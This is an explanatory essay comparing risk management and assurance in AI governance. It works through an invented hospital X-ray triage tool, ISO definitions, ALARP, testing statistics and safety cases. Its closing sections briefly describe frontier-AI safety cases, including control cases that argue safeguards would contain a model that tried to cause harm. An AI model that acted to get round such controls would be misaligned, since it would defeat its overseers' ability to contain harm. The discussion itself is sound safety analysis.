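# Risk management and assurance in AI governance, and what each means for audit and liability

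## What it means to manage a risk and to assure a requirement

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are based on two ideas, risk management and assurance, which lawmakers, standards bodies and companies often treat as the same. Risk management is the repeated process of identifying, estimating, judging, reducing and monitoring risks, so that an organisation deals sensibly with what could go wrong. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system or an organisation is true. The word also refers to the work of producing that confidence.

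A system can do well on risk management and badly on assurance, or the reverse. A developer can carefully study and document every hazard and still sell a product that fails. A product can also pass its test even though nobody asked whether the test covered the right thing.

### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to rank chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. The tool ranks 200,000 X-rays a year, of which 2,000 show an urgent finding. The stated requirement is that the tool misses at most 2% of urgent cases. A miss means the tool ranks an urgent X-ray as ordinary and the patient waits. One miss in four causes serious harm.

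If the tool only just meets its requirement, it misses 2 per cent of 2,000 cases, or 40 a year. A quarter of those misses lead to serious harm, so ten patients a year are still seriously harmed, or one for every 20,000 X-rays.

Assurance means judging whether the evidence justifies believing that the tool misses no more than 40 patients. Risk management deals with the ten who come to harm. It includes working out whether the hospital could reduce that number, for instance by having someone glance through the ordinary queue every few hours, and establishing who decided that the remaining harm was acceptable, and on what grounds. Better testing of the miss rate won't settle these questions. Making a sensible decision also requires knowing how many patients would come to harm without the tool, and the 2% requirement has no bearing on that.

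### Two definitions of risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known general guideline on risk management, ISO 31000. *Risk management* (ISO, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are the organisation's. It defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", with the purpose of creating and protecting value. ISO (2022) explained in a later vocabulary that the definitions are this broad because organisations increasingly use the same process to pursue opportunities as well as to fend off threats. A third edition of the guideline had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026.

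Risk has a narrower meaning in product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of standards by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so risk in this sense has no upside. Britain's product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), uses much the same definition. The standards bodies have long known about the two meanings. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) referred readers with safety questions to the separate safety guide.

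Insurance can reduce risk under one definition but not another. If the hospital buys a policy that pays out when patients sue, it reduces the effect of uncertainty on its budget, which is a risk in the ISO 31000 sense. But the expected number of seriously harmed patients is still ten, so the hospital has not reduced risk in the product-safety sense.

The definitions also differ on who decides which risks are acceptable. Under both, some risk remains after an organisation has taken measures to reduce it. Deciding whether to take this residual risk requires a rule, called a risk acceptability criterion. Under ISO 31000, top management and oversight bodies set the amount and type of risk the organisation may take. The safety guide instead ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society", and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. If a hospital board and its patients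 disagree about whether ten is tolerable, the choice of definition affects whose view counts.

In its safety guide, ISO/IEC advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take the word "safe" as a promise that no risk remains.

### Confidence in a claim

The most exact definition of assurance comes from software engineering. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary from ISO, the IEC and IEEE, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim must be a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a named property and how uncertain that value may be, for a stated time and under stated conditions.

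"The tool works well" is too vague to pass this test. "The tool misses at most 2% of urgent cases" comes much closer, but it leaves open what counts as urgent, which X-ray machines and patients the figure must hold for, how long it must hold, and how sure anyone needs to be. Until someone settles these points, two honest assessors could look at the same results and disagree about whether the claim is true.

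The same standard distinguishes two kinds of confidence that assurance might justify. The first is that the system, as built and operated, meets its specification, which here means a miss rate of 2% or less. The second is that the specification itself meets real needs. A test of the miss rate provides only the first.

Assurance can be worth paying for even when it changes nothing about the product. If a small test and a large test of a tool both find a miss rate of 1.5%, the large test has not improved the tool or helped any patient yet, but it gives the hospital better grounds for relying on the figure. ISO/IEC/IEEE counts this reduction in uncertainty as a benefit in its own right because it improves the decision that follows. Assurance is supposed to give people a more accurate understanding of the situation, unlike risk management, which is supposed to make harm less likely or less severe.

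The British government defines assurance more loosely. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), guidance from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how the system functions, and evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, perhaps against benchmarks from a standard. Communicating might take the form of a report, a dashboard or, eventually, a certificate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the same three verbs.

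The advantage of this version is that it includes the people who have to rely on the result. A hospital, for example, gains no confidence from evidence that stays in a developer's files. The weak point is "trustworthiness", which has no natural pass mark. DSIT says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and it partly addresses this problem by insisting on agreed standards to measure against.

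### From a requirement to a certificate

A requirement is a stated condition that a system or organisation either meets or does not meet. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the basic vocabulary for testing and certification, allows requirements to be detailed or general, so both "miss at most 2% of urgent cases" and "be appropriately transparent" qualify. An assessor can measure whether a system meets the first but has to use judgement on the second.

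An audit is a structured examination of evidence against criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The criteria must exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows which evidence to collect. Conformity assessment is the broader term for demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets, or does not meet, specified requirements, whether through a test, an inspection or an audit. A draft ISO/IEC standard links conformity assessment to assurance because such a demonstration can give assurance to interested parties.

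Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. If the X-ray developer hires an outside consultant and controls the work, ISO/IEC classes the result as a first-party assessment. If the hospital checks its supplier, that is a second-party assessment.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. UKAS, the national accreditation service, grants it in the United Kingdom. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and usually brings a duty to pay compensation.

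Certificates are easy to misread, because one that covers how an organisation is managed may not cover how well its products perform. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports a conference at which Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) explained that BSI tests products, such as medical devices, and certifies organisations. Its AI certificates are based on ISO 42001, a standard for management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to reach its objectives. The X-ray developer could hold a valid certificate of this kind even if nobody had measured how many urgent cases its tool misses.

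### Where the two ideas come from

Risk management grew out of insurance, finance and corporate control. Underwriters had to price the chance that a ship would sink. Companies that bought a lot of insurance began to ask which losses to prevent, which to bear themselves and which to pay someone else to bear. Banks applied similar thinking to loans and trades, and boards eventually wanted a single view of all the risks to their plans. ISO 31000 still reads like a document for boards because it makes top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing it.

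DSIT traces the word "assurance" to accountancy. Investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on an accountant's conclusion about them. Mark Cankett, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, told the ICAEW conference that finance has had more than 200 years to develop consistent approaches to this work, and that AI is far less settled.

The other source of assurance is safety engineering. An emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years, and the people who depend on it want reasons to believe that it will work when needed. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit to the regulator a "safety case", a documented argument that the installation is safe enough. The claims, arguments and evidence of the software standard belong to this tradition.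 The product-safety definition of risk does too, which is one reason the histories of risk management and assurance overlap.

### How one fits inside the other

Risk analysis comes first, because people need it to decide what to require. A buyer who skipped it might ask for a tool that is right 99% of the time. But only 1% of the X-rays are urgent, so a tool that ranked every X-ray as ordinary would meet that requirement. It would be right in 198,000 cases out of 200,000 and miss all 2,000 urgent patients. Using the one-in-four figure, 500 of them would suffer serious harm. A buyer who started from that harm would see that the requirement should limit the share of urgent X-rays the tool misses.

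What ISO/IEC/IEEE calls an "integrity level claim" turns a decision about risk into a statement that someone can test. It sets a requirement for a risk reduction measure, usually chosen so that the remaining risk is tolerable if the measure meets it.

Assurance then checks whether the measure works. ISO 31000 uses "control" for any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and ISO notes that controls may not always have the effect that people intended or assumed. The hospital uses the evidence from these checks to update its estimate of risk. If tests showed that the X-ray tool misses 3% of urgent cases, the hospital would have to plan for 60 misses and 15 seriously harmed patients, and reconsider whether it accepts them.

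Passing the 2% test doesn't check the other parts of the estimate, however. If one miss in two caused serious harm, instead of one in four, the tool could still meet its requirement while 20 patients a year were seriously harmed. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) address this in *AI Assurance*, a process guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. As well as testable requirements, they want the harm and likelihood of each risk to be testable, and their assurance plan includes tests of both.

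Risk management can also be the subject of assurance. For example, a developer might claim that it identified the foreseeable hazards and reviewed them every year. An auditor can give assurance on that claim by examining the records, without running the tool. This helps to explain why DSIT describes assurance as part of an organisation's risk management and also lists risk assessment as an assurance technique.

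### One word, several meanings

Risk management and assurance overlap, and people disagree about what "assurance" means. Robbins and colleagues define AI assurance as "a process for discovering, assessing, and managing risk" across a system's life, so that the system operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders. They base this on ISO 31000 and on standards for medical devices and functional safety. Their steps are to discover assurance needs, then characterise, evaluate and manage risks. Most people would call that risk management, although this MITRE process also covers whether the system is effective and meets its performance requirements. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) repeats the definition and brings together more than 50 existing frameworks, in part to standardise the terms.

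DSIT's own usage also varies. It has described assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating "trustworthiness" in its introductory guide, and "the risks posed by AI" elsewhere.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw another distinction, between audit and assurance. They say audits examine outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tend to be punitive, while assurance examines process as well as outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and helps the developer improve. They borrow this distinction from business accounting, but it fits poorly with the vocabulary of conformity assessment, in which an audit can examine processes and management systems. An assessor who also recommends improvements may be useful to a developer, but helping to fix a system is a different job from reporting on whether it meets a requirement.

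At the ICAEW conference, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, said that AI assurance has no fixed definition. His working definition was an evidence-based evaluation of AI against declared objectives and legal, technical and ethical requirements. BSI mostly uses the term "conformity assessment" instead of "assurance".

ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledges that usage varies between communities, but finds that all of them aim to reduce uncertainty, with the goal of "either achieving or showing a claim, or both". Much of the disagreement is about whether assurance means achieving a claim or showing it. For example, MITRE's process is largely meant to achieve claims, while an accountant's opinion is meant to show them. The X-ray developer needs to achieve a low miss rate, and the hospital needs someone to show that the rate is low, because it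 did not build the tool and cannot see inside it.

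## How the risk management cycle reaches a decision

Risk management leads to a decision about whether to use a system as it is, change it or do without it. Standards divide the work into slightly different steps, but the steps always form a cycle, because people revise their earlier estimates as they learn from using the system. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, has one of the most detailed versions. It would apply to the developer of the X-ray tool, and the hospital can follow much the same steps for its own use.

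ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a guide published in June, applies the standard to machine learning but does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the guide adds no new process or requirements.

### From scope to estimate

The cycle starts with the scope. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (Van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains that the manufacturer writes a risk management plan based on the intended use, including the patients, the users and the setting. If the X-ray developer intends the tool only for adults, they should state this in the description of intended use, because using it on children would then count as misuse. The plan also contains the risk acceptability criterion. Choosing it this early makes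 it harder to decide later that whatever risk remains must be acceptable.

Top management has to define and document the policy behind that criterion. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the general guidance on the standard, says this is because only people at that level can assign authority, set priorities and provide resources. The plan assigns the other responsibilities, so it also determines who signs the later records.

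The next step is to identify hazards. Engineers can work backwards from a harm to its possible causes (fault tree analysis) or forwards from a fault to its possible consequences (event tree analysis). If the harm is a patient waiting too long, the causes might include a missed finding, a network failure, or a radiologist who trusts the ranking so much that they only skim the ordinary queue. The team enters each hazard in a risk register. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, want the register to include the team's assumptions, its methods and every later change, so that an auditor can trace how the team compiled it.

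The team then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the expected harm:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here p is the probability of a harm, s is its severity, and n is the number of harms on the list. The chance that any one X-ray shows an urgent finding, the tool misses it and the patient is seriously harmed is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.00005. If each seriously harmed patient counts as one unit of severity, the expected harm from 200,000 X-rays a year is ten units. Network failures would add another term to the sum.

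Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how the harm is spread. A hazard that harms ten patients every year has the same expected harm as one that harms 10,000 patients once in a thousand years. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can contain and repair it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators who limit deaths usually set a different maximum likelihood for each size of accident.

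### The second reader

The team evaluates a risk by comparing the estimate with the criterion, and has to reduce the risk if it is too high. The ISO/IEC safety guide puts safer design first, protective devices second and warnings last, because devices can fail and people may not follow warnings. The X-ray developer could change the tool's cut-off so that it ranks more X-rays as urgent. The hospital could pay someone to check the ordinary queue. A leaflet about the miss rate would come last. Each measure can also create new risks. For example, changing the cut-off would make the urgent queue longer, so some urgent patients would wait behind people whose cases weren't urgent.

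Suppose the hospital hires a second reader for €600,000 a year, who prevents 60% of the serious harms. This averts six of the ten harms, at a cost of €100,000 each, and leaves four.

The arithmetic can't show whether four seriously harmed patients a year is acceptable, or whether €100,000 is a reasonable price for sparing one patient. If the same money would prevent eight serious harms in the emergency department, the hospital might do better to spend it there and accept the ten.

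Someone then has to accept the residual risk. Before a device goes on sale, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to review whether it carried out its plan and to record the results in a risk management report. The report goes into a file that links each hazard to its analysis, the measures against it and the remaining risk. The manufacturer also judges the overall residual risk, since several hazards that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together.

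The last step is monitoring. The hospital can count the misses when radiologists reach the ordinary queue, and follow up the patients. If the true average is ten serious harms a year, seven or thirteen in a single year would be normal, so it may take several years of data to show that the estimate was wrong.

### Ways to set the criterion

British safety law requires employers to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its guidance on court decisions. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Bampton (2025), in a presentation for the British Occupational Hygiene Society, adds that the comparison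 uses the net cost, so any money the second reader saved the hospital would be subtracted from the €600,000.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has no such tilt towards safety. If the hospital values an averted serious harm at €80,000, it would turn down a second reader who costs €100,000 per harm averted. Under ALARP it would probably have to hire one, because a cost 25% above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. A third reader, equally expensive and effective, would prevent only 2.4 of the remaining four harms, at €250,000 each. The hospital would have a better case for refusing, though how much better is unclear, because the court's test has no fixed ratio and HSE's guidance gives cost less weight as the risk grows. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague and stifles innovation. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.

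European medical device law is stricter. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that manufacturers must keep adding measures, regardless of expense, until the risk stops falling or the balance of benefit and risk gets worse.

A fixed numerical threshold removes the need to do this weighing in each case. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Operators have to apply ALARP between those two levels.

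But a threshold also needs a denominator. Suppose the hospital's limit is one serious harm in 10,000. With the second reader, four patients come to serious harm among 200,000 X-rays. That is one in 50,000, well within the limit. If the hospital counts only the 2,000 urgent patients, the rate is one in 500, far above the limit. Van Vroonhoven lists several denominators a manufacturer may choose, including each use, each device and each hour of use.

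The remaining option is to let the developer decide. ISO (2019) requires device manufacturers to set objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. AI rules mostly do the same. For instance, the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, leaves risk tolerance to organisations, regulators and others. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

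Developers often make this decision without calling it a decision. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that choosing an accuracy threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable and whether the threshold must hold for every relevant group. Setting the hospital's limit on missed cases at 2% means accepting ten serious harms a year, and lowering it to 1% would reduce that to five. If the limit applies only to the average across all patients, a few groups could bear most of the harm.

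### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face the same choice with much less data. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues noted that these companies had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Three of them had instead published capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. A model might reach one by giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Whether this leads to harm also depends on who wants such a weapon, who can access the model and how well society has prepared.

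A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack above a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues argued that such limits would let companies compare different dangers in the same units and stop them from deciding afterwards that a risk was acceptable. But the estimates were too unreliable to decide whether to release a model, so they recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

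Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier developers still mostly use capability thresholds, often without a safety margin. Many also measure only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks small, but the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level.

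Researchers have also tried to improve the estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often attackers attempt an attack by the probability that they succeed and the damage if they do. For cyberattacks, they first estimate these numbers for attackers without AI, then ask experts how the numbers would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges to produce a distribution of possible yearly damage.

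As a check, an expert reviewer received twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and catching three planted errors doesn't show that the other nine numbers were right.

### Where the cycle breaks

A hazard that nobody has thought of is left out of the total risk estimate, which has the same effect as setting its probability to zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that many current models of AI risk may therefore give only a lower bound. A lower bound can help a company decide what to fix first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe enough, because the missing hazards could easily push the total over the limit.

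The probabilities may also be little more than guesses. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, if current trends continue. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if a single event would set off all of them. The survey answers are consistent with either figure. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified.

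Some researchers want to replace scarce human experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests the idea, acknowledges that these models can give confident estimates with little basis.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range for each probability and describing how strong the supporting knowledge is. Suppose the hospital knows only that between 10% and 50% of misses cause serious harm. Then the tool seriously harms between 4 and 20 patients a year, and the second reader costs between €50,000 and €250,000 for each harm averted. The range is less convenient than a single figure of €100,000, but it shows the board how much the cost per harm averted depends on the uncertain share of misses that cause serious harm.

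Many organisations avoid numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. A matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might treat 1 to 10 events a year as "occasional" and 11 to 100 as "frequent", and put any event that harms 1 to 10 people in the same severity band. Hazard A happens 9 times a year and harms 9 people each time, which is 81 people a year. Hazard B happens 11 times a year and harms 2 people each time, which is 22. The matrix ranks B above A, although A harms nearly four times as many people.

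Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such errors are built into the method. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones rare, which is common in safety work. Talbot (2018) still finds matrices useful for keeping a workshop on track and presenting results quickly. Those seem fair uses, as long as nobody treats the colour of a square as permission to accept a risk. Van Vroonhoven likewise warns that a risk chart is not an acceptability criterion by itself.

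Finally, the party that sets the criterion may profit from a lax one. The X-ray developer earns money from sales and the hospital saves €600,000 if it skips the second reader, but the patients bear the harm. Fixing the criterion in advance only partly solves this. Koessler and colleagues warn that it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If the limit were five serious harms a year, the hospital could meet it without hiring anyone by assuming that one miss in ten causes serious harm, instead of one in four.

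Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate before any testing starts. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting the limit. The developer then no longer sets it, but someone independent still has to check the estimate.

### Acting before there is a test

The best argument for risk management is that it lets people act on hazards that nobody can yet test for. The second reader may catch urgent findings that the developer never thought to test for. Under ISO 14971, a team that can't estimate a probability lists the possible consequences and uses them to decide what to do.

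Even poor estimates can be good enough to choose between measures. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show that the same measure would reduce it most. Whether the X-ray tool seriously harms 4 patients a year or 20, a second reader who prevents 60% of those harms is better for patients than a leaflet that prevents hardly any. The hospital can hire the reader now and improve its estimate afterwards.

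## How an assurance claim is built and tested

A rough estimate can justify hiring a second reader, but a developer who tells a hospital that the X-ray tool misses at most 2% of urgent cases needs stronger evidence. The hospital also needs to know how well that evidence supports the claim.

### The parts of a claim

A usable version of the claim must add the conditions under which it holds, a rule for deciding which cases are urgent, and a level of confidence. For example, it might be that, for adults at hospitals with the listed X-ray machines, version 3 of the tool ranks no more than 2% of urgent X-rays as ordinary, with 95% confidence, where an X-ray is urgent if two radiologists independently call it so.

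Assessors call such rules criteria. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the general standard accountants follow for assurance on anything other than past financial information. It requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria lead different assessors to similar results, which is why the claim has to say who decides what is urgent. Complete criteria leave out nothing that would change the user's decision. Counting only misses would fail this test, because a tool that ranked all 200,000 X-rays as urgent would miss none but be useless. An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable normally has to refuse the job.

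Evidence has to be good as well as plentiful. Ten thousand X-rays that the developer used to train the tool would be poor evidence, since its training already included the answers.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Results from a university hospital support a claim about a rural one only if the patients and machines are similar enough, and someone has to explain why they are. Evidence about a developer's working methods needs an argument too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge assuming the link between a good process and good results without trying to prove it.

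Confidence in an AI system depends on the evidence, so it can differ between two users of the same system. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model through a randomised rollout, records every case in which a doctor overrules it, and monitors changes in the model's errors. The second let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can therefore defend its decision to use the model much better. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to decide how much confidence they need before they look at the evidence, and to ask for more when safety is at stake.

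### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher of the two, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The accountant then gives a positive opinion, for example that the developer's claim about the miss rate is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and concludes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

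For limited assurance on the 2% claim, the accountant would learn how the developer produced the figure, identify where errors were likely, and check those places. The accountant might ask how the developer chose the test X-rays and recalculate the miss rate. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would also have to examine the controls over the figure, such as the rule that keeps training X-rays out of the test, and do more than ask the staff whether the rule exists.

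In both reasonable and limited assurance, an error matters if it could reasonably influence the user's decision. Limited assurance only makes the accountant more likely to miss such an error. The IAASB also doesn't let accountants switch to limited assurance just because they can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance.

Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. A statistician's 95% confidence covers only sampling error, whereas an accountant also has to consider mislabelled X-rays, missing records and fraud. Few accountants could judge all of this without a machine learning expert, but the accountant remains solely responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

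### How many urgent X-rays to test

Suppose the tool's true miss rate is p. The chance that it handles one urgent case correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a tool that misses 2% of cases to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 2%, the answer is 148.3, so the tester needs 149 urgent cases without a miss. Only 1% of X-rays are urgent, so the hospital would have to go through about 14,900 X-rays, or four weeks' work, to find them.

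The 95% confidence describes the test, not the chance that a tool which passes is good. If 20 developers each submitted a tool that missed exactly 2% of urgent cases, about one tool would pass.

The test is also hard on good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, would get through 149 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. The tester can allow some misses in a larger sample, as long as the total chance of that many misses or fewer is still at most 5% for a tool at the 2% limit:

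| Misses allowed | Urgent cases in the test | Chance that a tool with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |

A failed test is weak evidence that a tool is bad, and a developer with a good tool has reason to pay for a bigger test. But the tester has to choose the test plan in advance. Suppose the tester starts with 149 cases, sees one miss, and then continues to 236, hoping to see no more. A tool that misses 2% of cases can now pass with either no misses in 149 cases or one in 236, which raises its chance of passing from about 5% to 7.5%.

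Stricter requirements need much larger samples. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 urgent cases without a miss, which is every urgent case the hospital sees in a year and a half.

If the requirement has to hold for each of five patient groups, the tester needs 149 urgent cases from each group, or 745 in total. Without separate tests, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would contribute about 15 cases to a test of 149, and 15 cases without a miss only rule out miss rates above 18%. A tool that missed 1% in every group would pass all five separate tests only once in about 1,800 attempts, so a realistic test would have to be several times larger than 745 cases.

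All these figures treat the cases as independent. Ten X-rays of the same patient provide much less evidence than X-rays of ten patients. The radiologists' labels also have to be right, because if the radiologists overlook the same faint shadow as the tool, it won't be counted as a miss.

A tool that passes a test of 149 cases could still leave up to ten patients a year seriously harmed. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the expected number would be one every two years.

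### A certificate for an emergency brake

Levy and Perl want to turn statistical testing into a formal certificate for neural networks. In the first of two stages, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must cope with, ε. In the second stage, the developer calculates an upper bound on the failure rate within that range. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ. Outsiders can repeat the test without seeing inside the network.

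The calculation uses a method called RoMA. It makes many slightly altered copies of a test image, runs them through the network, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. It can therefore estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

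On small, 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But when testers add typing errors, the scores of large language models often don't follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method can't support a formal certificate in those cases.

Their worked example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it between glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. If P is the chance of failure in each condition and ω is how often the car meets that condition, the developer has to show that:

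ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹

Levy and Perl name Hoeffding's inequality as the formula for the sampling margin, but they did not test a real brake or calculate how many images the test would need. Keeping the margin below δ with confidence 1 − α requires n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²) images. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take a computer 73 years to check at a billion images a second. The inequality is conservative at ordinary failure rates too. For the X-ray tool, it would require 3,745 urgent cases without a miss, instead of 149.

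A more basic problem is that gRoMA starts with images the network already classifies correctly. If the brake missed a pedestrian in a clear picture, the estimate would not include that failure. The certificate would show how well the network keeps its correct answers when images are disturbed, but the buyer would still need an ordinary test of how often its answers are correct. The first stage of the proposal seems more useful than the second. An authority could publish an acceptable failure rate in advance and let developers use simpler statistics to prove they meet it.

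### Joining claims into a case

Besides the miss rate, the hospital relies on staff noticing when the tool stops working and on radiologists reaching the ordinary queue before patients deteriorate. An assurance case joins claims about conditions like these into a structured argument from evidence to one main claim. The safety case that the Piper Alpha inquiry recommended is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety.

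The main claim for the X-ray tool might be that it is safe enough for adult patients at this hospital. One supporting claim would be that it misses 2% of urgent cases, and the evidence would be the test on 149 such cases. The case also needs an argument that the X-rays in that test resemble the ones the hospital will see next year. Another supporting claim might be that staff notice an outage quickly, with records of drills as evidence. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree, so that a critic can point to the branch that fails.

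British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the industries that use them, engineers start the safety case early in development and revise it until the system is retired.

### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024, two groups of researchers, led by Clymer and by Buhl, brought safety cases to frontier AI, proposing them as a way to justify releasing a model. The UK's AI Security Institute began researching them the same year, and its researchers have since sketched cases of two types. An inability case is an argument that a model lacks the skill to do a given harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. A control case is an argument that the safeguards around a model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety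 cases in their frontier AI frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues think most of this work uses the method's name without following the method. Many of the proposed cases are written after development and argue that a model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. In aviation, the argument that an engine is safe rests on careful choices engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of it. A comparable case for a language model would cover decisions made long before release, such as whether to remove material on biological weapons from the training data. Feakins and colleagues also found a published sketch that attached evidence directly to the claim that a model posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

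*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that a system's safety depends on where people use it, and the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where that will be. The company that builds the final product has to identify the hazards, but it knows little about the model inside.

The developer could help by giving customers a safety case for the model as a component. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that customers would benefit from this, but that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available. A hospital that built its triage tool on a frontier model would have to leave the part of its argument about the model unsupported or support it with its own tests.

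### Why a system that passes can still fail

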